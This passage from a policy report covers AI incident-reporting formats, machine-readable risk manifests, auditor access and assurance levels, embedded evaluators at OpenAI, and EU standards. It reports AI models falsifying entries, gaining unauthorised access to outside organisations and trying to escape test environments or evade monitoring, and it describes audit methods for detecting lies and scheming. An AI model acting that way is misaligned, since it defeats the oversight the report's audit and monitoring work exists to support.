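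Only seven criteria in the OECD's framework are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's role, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the system's name and version are optional. Making these fields optional makes it easier for the public to report, but someone would need them to match two reports. The framework also has no field for an incident number, even though the OECD's own monitor numbers its entries. Offices that adopt the framework may make more fields mandatory, and the date, developer and system version would be good ones to add first.

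Perset and colleagues planned to test the framework by letting people submit incidents to the OECD's monitor, and encouraged national authorities to try the framework too. The OECD's methodology page describes the submission process as still under development, though the monitor already uses some of the criteria to describe incidents it finds in the news. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, including the Netherlands, use the framework to share information internally. There is little evidence yet of how well records transfer from one authority to another.

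The European Commission has produced two templates for different parts of the AI Act. The one for general-purpose models with systemic risk appeared on 4 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that its fields follow the Code of Practice. Providers can use it to show that they have met their reporting duty. According to act legal, the Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

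The other template covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The European Commission invited comments on a draft in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and the consultation ran until 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (European Commission, 2025), handles dates and report versions well. It has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. It also records whether a report is initial, a follow-up or final, and has a space for the authority's reference number. But that number comes from one national authority, so it would not by itself connect reports about the same system in France and Germany.

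A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* adds that the Commission wants its approach to fit the OECD's framework. The guidance also limits double reporting in finance, where firms already report major technology failures under a separate EU law. They would file an AI Act report as well only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

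A single entry point for the EU would go further, but it is not yet available for AI incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, where companies would file reports under several data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), asked for the AI Act to be included too.

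Governments then disagreed about the portal. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several objected to its complexity and to the security risk of collecting so many reports in one place. Cyprus, which chaired the negotiations until the end of June 2026, proposed a compromise in which ENISA would set up an information point on incident reporting, and more than a dozen countries supported it. An information point might tell a company where to report, but the company could still have to send several reports. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* shows that the May 2026 deal to simplify the AI Act was separate, so it did not create the portal.

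FLARE-AI covers a wider class of problems than these official schemes. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a condition or behaviour that could allow unwanted effects, whether or not it has caused harm yet. Users of their open-source tool first report whether harm has occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the flaw. They also report whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the tool directs those cases to specialised authorities because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and the long version has up to 30.

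The tool then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can keep or send to developers, security agencies and incident databases. By default it stores nothing centrally, so the reporter controls who receives the file. This is useful because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

In the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team then clarified terms and added "unknown" options. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to the tool. The team has not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The tool also does not format reports for regulators, so a developer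 cannot rely on it to meet New York's deadline.

Their sample file shows that machine-readable records still need checking. The field for the affected system names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description is about extracting parts of two other OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. Software that sorted reports by the system field would file this one under the wrong model. OpenAI would still receive the report because it owns all three models, but if the models had come from different companies, the report could have gone to the wrong company.

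### From written answers to comparable documentation

Incident reports are more useful when the recipient can look up the model involved, so model documentation needs to be as easy to exchange as the reports. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024), Partnership on AI compared the developer documentation called for in eight policy frameworks. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the EU's Code of Practice and the three state frontier laws. The organisation's more recent governance stack and thematic map do not provide a record that could satisfy several frameworks at once.

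The Hiroshima Process reporting framework comes closer because it gives every company the same 39 questions. The OECD launched it in February 2025 and published its first analysis, covering 20 organisations, that September. Participation is voluntary, so the answers don't cover companies that chose not to take part.

Companies answer largely in their own words, which makes comparison difficult. One might write that it tests for dangerous capabilities "regularly", and another that it tests before "major releases". A reader could not tell which company tests more often, and software could not check either answer. Free text is still the best way to explain an unusual decision, but dates, model versions and test names would be more useful in separate fields.

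### A machine-readable risk manifest

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose putting such facts into a "risk manifest", which they also call a nutrition label. This structured file would accompany an AI system across borders. Laws would still set the limits, and the manifest would give regulators a standard way to read the evidence. Their short sample manifest describes an invented system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first.

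| Field | Sample value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | RawModel-1 | A name, without a version |
| Purpose | Healthcare triage decision support | The use for which the developer offers the system |
| Data | Clinical notes from EU hospitals | Where the data came from |
| Equalised odds score | 0.92 | A measure of whether error rates are similar across groups. The record does not name the groups or explain the scale |
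| Disparate impact ratio | 0.87 | One group receives a favourable result at 87% of another group's rate |
| Training emissions | 75 tons of CO₂ | The estimated emissions from training |
| Energy in use | 0.05 kWh per 1,000 | The record does not specify 1,000 of what |
| Limitations | Not validated for pediatric patients | A hospital should not rely on it for children |
| Regulatory alignment | High-risk under the EU AI Act, "Manage" in NIST's risk management framework | Where the system fits in two sets of rules |

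A hospital's software could read this file and automatically block the system in a children's ward, which would be hard to do from a long PDF. The energy figure shows why a common format also needs agreed definitions. A longer sample in the same paper gives 2.1 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). If the short sample's figure were also per 1,000 tokens, its system would use about 24 times as much energy, but if it were per 1,000 patients, the two figures could not be compared.

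The longer sample fixes several of these problems. It has a version number, a date, a digital signature and a "fingerprint", a code that is calculated from the model file and changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint is necessary even within the paper, because both samples use the name RawModel-1 for different systems, one that ranks patients and one that ranks job applicants. If an incident report included the same fingerprint, an investigator could use it to find the right documentation.

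The longer record also includes a crosswalk, a table that matches its fields to concepts in the AI Act and to the functions in NIST's framework. A regulator can use it to find the evidence for a particular requirement. The record would be less helpful to someone applying the frontier laws, because the sample includes the electricity used in training but not the number of operations, which the compute thresholds are based on. It also lists an incident rate without any incident numbers. Both would be simple to add, since Wasi and colleagues designed the manifest to accept extensions.

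Wasi and colleagues' main precedent is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which companies implement with the help of the security standard ISO 27001 and a set of design principles called Privacy by Design. They acknowledge that ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, whereas a manifest has to describe how a model behaves. They see a close parallel between the manifest itself and the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, buyers can search their lists to see which of their products contain that component. A US executive order and government purchasing rules helped make these lists a standard expectation without an international treaty. Wasi and colleagues hope public buyers will do the same for risk manifests.

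The comparison with software works well for the parts of a manifest that identify a model and its origins, but less well for measurements of behaviour. An outsider can often inspect a program to see whether it contains a component, but a fairness score depends on who ran the test, whose data they used and the conditions they ran it under.

### False entries, disputed metrics and ageing formats

Wasi and colleagues accept that a developer could fill in a manifest falsely, and they distinguish integrity from truthfulness. A digital signature establishes integrity because it reveals any change made after the developer signed the file, but it cannot establish that the figures were true to begin with. If a developer tested its recruitment tool on 50,000 applications chosen to make the tool look fair, the signature would be valid and the test data would match its fingerprint, but the result would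 still be misleading.

One proposal is for independent auditors to repeat the developer's evaluation on the same test data, without retraining the model. This would expose an invented score, and the signed record would prove who had made the false claim. To catch a badly chosen test set, the auditor would also need to examine how the developer selected it, or run the model on different data. The manifest should therefore show regulators which figures an outsider has checked and which come only from the developer.

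Developers might also improve a reported score without making the system safer. Wasi and colleagues would require them to explain their choice of measure and let outsiders spot-check the live system, and would have certificates withdrawn if the system's behaviour drifted from the certified results. These safeguards are sensible, but the checks need funding and someone needs the power to withdraw certificates, neither of which a shared file format would provide.

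Fairness raises a different problem, because honest experts can measure it in conflicting ways. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A system selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so it selects 40 men and 20 women. It passes a test called equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified applicants. But it fails a test called demographic parity, which compares selection rates among all applicants, because it selects 40% of the men and only 20% of the women.

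Wasi and colleagues leave the choice of definition open and would require each manifest to state the definition, the groups, the measured value and the legal threshold, so that different jurisdictions could interpret the same file. This prevents readers from mistaking one measure for another, but an authority that requires demographic parity could not calculate it from an equal opportunity score alone. Giving the underlying counts for each group, as in the example, would let each authority calculate its own measure, though counts for small groups might need some protection because they can reveal information about individuals.

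The last objection is that a fixed format will soon be out of date. Wasi and colleagues propose separate modules with version numbers, so that a standards body could revise the energy fields without changing the fairness fields. Major versions would appear every few years, and specialised extensions could change more often. They also want standards to specify what a developer must demonstrate and let the developer choose the method.

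Versioning has a drawback, because offices must still be able to read old records. If a new version redefined "incident rate" but kept the same field name, a company's record could suddenly appear to improve. A cautious standards body would keep the old field, add a new one and publish the conversion between them where one exists. It could also freeze the few fields that rarely need to change, such as the event number, the dates and the model's fingerprint, and let the others change.

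Wasi and colleagues expect large public buyers to require manifests within one to two years, major cloud companies to settle on a format after about three years, and formal standardisation to take four or five. Their paper offers worked examples but no trial with regulators or companies. As a useful first trial, two offices could exchange a few dozen records about real incidents and count how many the recipient matched to the right event and model without asking for more information.

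## Giving auditors the access their task requires

Even a well-designed record contains only what the developer entered, so anyone checking it needs access to the evidence behind it. An auditor cannot tell whether a company follows its published safety framework without seeing how it makes decisions, or whether an incident report is complete without seeing the logs. Similarly, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard covers how a company manages AI, and an assessor who read only the company's policies could confirm little more than that they exist.

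Developers usually decide how much access auditors get. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but describes that access only in general terms.

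### Kinds of access and the claims they support

The claims in this table are illustrations. An auditor often needs several kinds of access to test one claim.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | A claim it could support | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model's answers to the auditor's prompts | The released model refuses a given set of requests for help with cyberattacks | Whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
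| Internal model data | Unedited reasoning and the calculations inside the model | The model's explanation to the user matches its own reasoning | Why training produced the behaviour |
| Training records | Training data, reward settings and checkpoints (saved earlier versions of the model) | Training did not reward the model for deceiving its developer | How staff use the finished model |
| Logs | Records of use, monitoring alerts and responses to them | No monitored copy tried to leave its test environment in June | What unmonitored copies did |
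| Staff interviews | How people made decisions, including those they did not write down | On-call staff know when they must stop a test | Whether their accounts are accurate |

The Hugging Face breach shows why auditors need more than one kind of access. An auditor could have queried the models extensively without learning that staff had let the test continue after the first alert. Interviews alone would not have revealed the models' falsified entries, which METR found by examining transcripts.

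### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors may both conclude that a developer's safeguards work, although one spent a week testing a model and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence each conclusion deserves.

| Level | What the audit requires | What it can establish or rule out | Is it feasible? |
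|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system. It cannot rule out that the company misled the auditor | Yes. This is the peak of current practice and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system. Deception remains possible | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
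| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, and a review of all relevant systems, processes and risks | More than AAL-2, but still not enough to rule out significant deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The deepest checking, with the fewest assumptions | It can rule out deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusion | Not yet |

When an audit report states its assurance level, the next organisation to use it can see how much of a finding depends on the developer's own statements. If an insurer receives an AAL-1 report that unreleased model weights are secure, it should ask to see evidence from the security systems before insuring against theft. It could rely more on an AAL-2 report. An attorney general investigating whether the company had lied to its auditor could not settle the question with either report alone.

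The level describes the audit, not the company's safety, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit. An unfavourable finding can be strong evidence even at AAL-1, because a company has little reason to invent facts that make it look worse.

Confidence in an audit finding also falls as the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. An organisation that relies on a finding therefore needs to know the model version and those conditions as well as the level of assurance.

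### Testing how much access an audit needs

The levels link greater confidence to deeper access, but deeper access helps with some tasks more than others. Goyal and colleagues measured this by simulating auditors with varying resources. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network, called a probe. They gave each probe what a real auditor would see, trained it to answer an audit question, and checked its answers on new cases against the correct ones.

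They varied three resources:

- Model access began with the model's final output. The next step added numerical scores or word probabilities, and further steps added hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.
- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts available.
- Compute meant the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

They ran every combination 64 times, changing the random starting conditions.

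| Task | Models audited | Data | Size of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped a model's response for another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

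For the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the demographic parity gap:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The selection rates of 40% and 20% in the earlier hiring example give a gap of 0.20. Goyal and colleagues trained some classifiers to have large gaps and others to have small ones, then measured the probe's average error in estimating them. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced this error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs, which the auditor can already see.

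Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. In this task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, so the response looked plausible. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

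Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With all of these, the average was about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

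In the lie-detection task, the language models followed instructions to deceive users about statements they otherwise judged correctly. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

With the reply text alone, audit quality also varied by model, from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of Gemma could give Mistral's auditors too little access.

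### When more data can replace deeper access

Goyal and colleagues plot "level curves", which connect combinations of resources that give the same audit quality, as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height. The average results for lie detection illustrate how to read them. The figure of 0.73 follows from their report that the extra transcripts added about 0.17.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
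|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A developer can sometimes give an auditor more transcripts instead of access to a model's hidden layers, depending on how accurate the audit has to be. An auditor with access to one hidden layer reaches a score of 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while an auditor without that access does not reach it even with 3,000. The second auditor could reach 0.85 with somewhere between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, so more data could replace access if that score were good enough. Mistral was an exception, because more data could make up for the lack of access to its hidden layers.

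In the fairness task, an auditor can easily make up for limited access with more queries, since extra queries usually help more than extra access does. In the manipulation task, an auditor who sees only predictions cannot do this, because the curve for that level of access stays at 0.50 however much data the auditor collects.

More access did not make the lie detectors dependable in new situations. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In a test where models changed their answers under pressure from a potentially harmful situation, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More data sometimes made these results worse, possibly because the probes had fit details specific to the lies in their training data.

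These simulations are a better guide to which resources matter than to how much a real auditor needs. The small classifiers took five inputs, and their published layer sizes imply 865 parameters each, so the largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. The language models had up to 72 billion parameters, while the probes used on them had at most 30,000. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers, which a real auditor does not. Their charts show the best of the 64 runs, although they point out that other audit methods might do better with the same resources.

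The experiments did not vary access to training records, company logs or staff, so they offer no evidence against the deeper access that evaluators want when assessing how a company trains and supervises its models.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can see material that outsiders normally cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, and models may recognise that they are being tested.

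Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November the company announced a first group of four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the evaluators' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it plans to examine | Access described at the start |
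|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
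| Goodfire | Problems that appear in the model's internal calculations during training | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own platform |

This is much more than members of the public can see, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the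 relationships.

The dispute grew in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

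If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale's concern is justified. One claim Apollo planned to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but records from part of a training run contain no evidence about how models behaved when employees later used them.

Embedding can also weaken independence. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work may still make models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as a check on the company.

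### Outside auditors, secure facilities and legal protection

Outside auditors with less access are easier to keep independent, and many of them can examine the same model. They are well suited to questions about outputs, such as whether a recruitment tool treats two groups differently, but poorly placed to judge an unreleased model or find out whether anyone read its monitoring alerts.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It assessed companies rather than single models and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, so assessments did not have to wait for a product launch. However, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

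Secure facilities let auditors examine sensitive material without taking it away. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on OpenAI's devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team could see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share directly. But a summary is a weaker basis for a finding, because an auditor who cannot see the original cannot easily tell what the summary left out.

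Legal protection helps people who have no agreement with the developer. A researcher who tries to get around a public model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use, and could lose the account or face a lawsuit. A "safe harbour" protects such work when the researcher acts in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to people who follow established good practice, and would still hold anyone who causes real harm responsible. This would encourage more testing of released models with little burden on developers. It would not let anyone see training records or internal models, so it cannot replace negotiated access.

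### Trade secrets, privacy and publication

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can help outsiders infer a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a competing model on its answers. Internal access exposes more, and logs may contain users' private conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

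Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled conditions. This is a good answer to the claim that sharing is too dangerous in principle, but it is less helpful when the confidential information is also the evidence an auditor needs. For instance, the reward settings used in training might be commercially valuable and also explain why a model learned to deceive. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

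The companies' public promises went further than their negotiating positions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

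OpenAI's November agreements were a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

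Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce does not list any regulator among the recipients. The public would therefore not see Transluce's results for a model like the unreleased one that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

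*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, provided the delay has a fixed end. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators share their conclusions, purpose and methods but withhold details that could endanger the public, such as hazardous biological data or ways around safeguards.

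Government testing would not guarantee that the public sees the results. In June, US officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### How to choose access for a claim

The auditor and developer can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on the claim before they discuss access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) takes this approach, starting from four claims that a developer should be able to support. One is that models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. An audit of that claim could proceed as follows:

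1. State the claim precisely. "Our models are under control" is too vague to test. A better version would be "No copy of Model X tried to disable or evade monitoring during internal use between January and March."
2. List the ways it could be false. The monitoring might have missed an attempt, some copies might have run without monitoring, or staff might have dismissed a real alert as an error.
3. Match access to each possibility. The auditor needs a full list of the places where the model ran, the logs, the alerts, and interviews with staff whom the auditor chooses. Permission to stage harmless escape attempts would show whether the monitoring catches them. The auditor probably does not need a copy of the model's weights, so the developer can keep that secret.
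4. Check that the amount of data can support the claim. If the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempts, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Among a million sessions, that would allow about 1,000 attempts. A claim of "none" therefore requires a search of all the logs, with tests of how often the search misses something.
5. If the developer refuses access, look for a substitute or narrow the claim. More queries may be enough for a fairness audit. Here, an auditor who received only training records could report on behaviour in those records, but should give no opinion on internal use.
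6. Keep a record of the audit itself. It should include the model version, the dates, who selected the samples, what access the auditor requested and received, and any redactions. Transluce plans to publish which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined.
7. Agree in advance who will see the result. The board could receive the full report, along with any regulator that needs the evidence. The public version should contain the conclusion, the assurance level and the effect of any missing evidence. If the auditor finds a dangerous flaw, the agreement should set a date after which the auditor may publish it, whether or not the developer has finished the repair.

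## Relying on another body's standard, audit or certificate

An insurer, a hospital or a foreign regulator may want to use an auditor's conclusion without repeating the audit. This saves money and lets a small organisation benefit from access that only a larger one could negotiate. But it also passes any mistake in the audit on to everyone who relies on it.

Before accepting someone else's finding, ask:

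- What did the assessor examine? It might be a company, a product, one version of a model or a set of documents.
- Against which requirement? A pass is only as demanding as the rule behind it.
- Who did the work, who paid them, and who checks their competence?
- What access did they have? A stated assurance level answers much of this.
- Until when does the finding hold, and what would end it sooner?

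### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a chatbot that advises nurses on doses, and the supplier offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) classifies ISO/IEC 42001 as a management-system standard, so the certificate covers how the supplier runs its AI work.

| Question | Typical answer for the certificate | What the hospital still needs to find out |
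|---|---|---|
| What did the assessor examine? | The management system, within a stated scope | Whether the scope includes the team that built the chatbot |
| Against which requirement? | The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and the controls the supplier selected | What error rate the supplier considers acceptable |
| Who did the work? | A certification body that the supplier paid | Whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier for this standard |
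| With what access? | Policies, interviews and a sample of records | Whether the sample included the chatbot's test results |
| Until when does it hold? | Usually three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year | Whether the supplier has changed the model since the last visit |

A reader can answer several of these questions from two documents. The scope statement describes the activities the certificate covers. The statement of applicability lists the controls the supplier applies and its reasons for leaving others out.

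The standard lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The supplier might decide that wrong advice in 5% of cases is tolerable, measure a rate of 4%, record the result and have a manager approve it. An assessor could find that all of this meets the standard. A hospital that can accept an error rate of no more than 0.1% should still reject the chatbot, but it would not know this from the certificate alone.

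Agarwal and Nene (2025) observe in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that ISO/IEC 42001 does not directly address fairness, although it helps a company set up processes for dealing with bias.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate under the standard. In 2026 one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The incident does not prove the certifier made a mistake, because a company can follow a sound process and still build a model that misbehaves. But nobody should have read the certificate as evidence that Anthropic's models would stay inside their test environments.

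The certificate still lets a buyer reasonably infer that someone at the company is responsible for managing AI risk and that an outsider has looked for records of that work. It also gives the buyer a starting point for requesting the chatbot's own test results.

### From a legal requirement to a certificate

Agarwal and Nene divide the path from a law to a certificate into five layers. A law might require recruitment software to treat applicants fairly. A standard then defines the kinds of bias that matter, and an assessment procedure sets out how to test for them. Software tools and metrics produce the results, and a certifier confirms that the system meets the requirement.

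The paper applies the framework to fairness, which researchers and standards bodies have worked on for years, and to incident reporting, which was much less developed when it was written.

| Layer and main owners | Fairness | Incident reporting, as Agarwal and Nene found it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies: governments and international organisations | The EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles | Few legal duties, and no universal reporting structure |
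| Standards: standards organisations | A technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027 | No globally accepted definition or record format |
| Assessment procedures: standards organisations | A draft IEEE standard on evaluating fairness | Each database verifies and classifies incidents in its own way |
| Tools and metrics: researchers and industry | Open-source toolkits and measures such as demographic parity | Staff enter records by hand, with few tools for detecting incidents |
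| Certification: developers and auditors | A few schemes, with limited recognition | No certification of reporting practices |

Part of the last column is out of date. California has required incident reports since January 2026, and the OECD's framework and the European Commission's templates now provide some common fields. The lower layers have changed less. The frontier laws specify when a developer must report but set no common method for rating an incident's severity or finding its cause, so two assessors could grade the same report differently.

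Agarwal and Nene would fill the last gap by having auditors or regulators certify companies that follow standard reporting procedures. A certificate could show that a company trains its staff and keeps complete logs, but not that any particular report was complete or that staff would recognise the next incident. OpenAI had a monitoring tool and on-call staff in June 2026, but the test continued.

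The framework is useful for finding gaps. With it, a legislature that has passed a reporting duty can see that it still lacks a severity scale, and a certifier can see that it has no agreed test to apply. The two case studies are weaker evidence that the framework improves oversight, because they sort existing work into layers but don't test whether anyone who used the layers did better.

The fairness case also includes an Indian standard. It uses the "Fairness Score", which Agarwal of India's Department of Telecommunications helped devise. The standard covers only supervised learning on tabular data, such as a program that scores job applicants from a spreadsheet, so a certificate based on it would be poor evidence about a chatbot that interviews applicants.

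### The EU's standards and the delayed high-risk duties

The EU has formalised reliance on standards more than any other jurisdiction. A standard becomes "harmonised" under the AI Act when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act only after that publication, and contrary evidence can still overturn the presumption.

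According to the European Parliament's research service, the only such standard by late October 2026 was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. A company that had followed the text since August therefore gained a presumption of conformity only from 14 October.

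The gap exists because the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before publishing the reference, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This review matters to anyone relying on a standard because it is a public authority's check on text written by private standards bodies.

EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which concerns the provider's quality management. A company that follows the standard still needs other evidence that its recruitment software, for example, is accurate, robust and secure. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong.

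The standards that would help with those requirements are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging all went out for comment as drafts in May 2026. *prEN 18282* is planned for publication on 12 January 2027 and *prEN 18229-1* on 30 May 2027.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

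EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard appears on schedule and takes equally long, the new timetable will give providers about three months to use it before the first duties begin. If it is delayed again, they may have to prove compliance without it.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure in October 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with enough support at the comment stage can skip the final formal vote, and that the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The first version may therefore contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out, so a buyer should check which version a supplier followed.

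Outsiders also find it hard to follow how EU standards for AI are drafted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address this.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, and by October the Commission had not requested one. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but signing the code does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

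### Overlapping standards and superficial compliance

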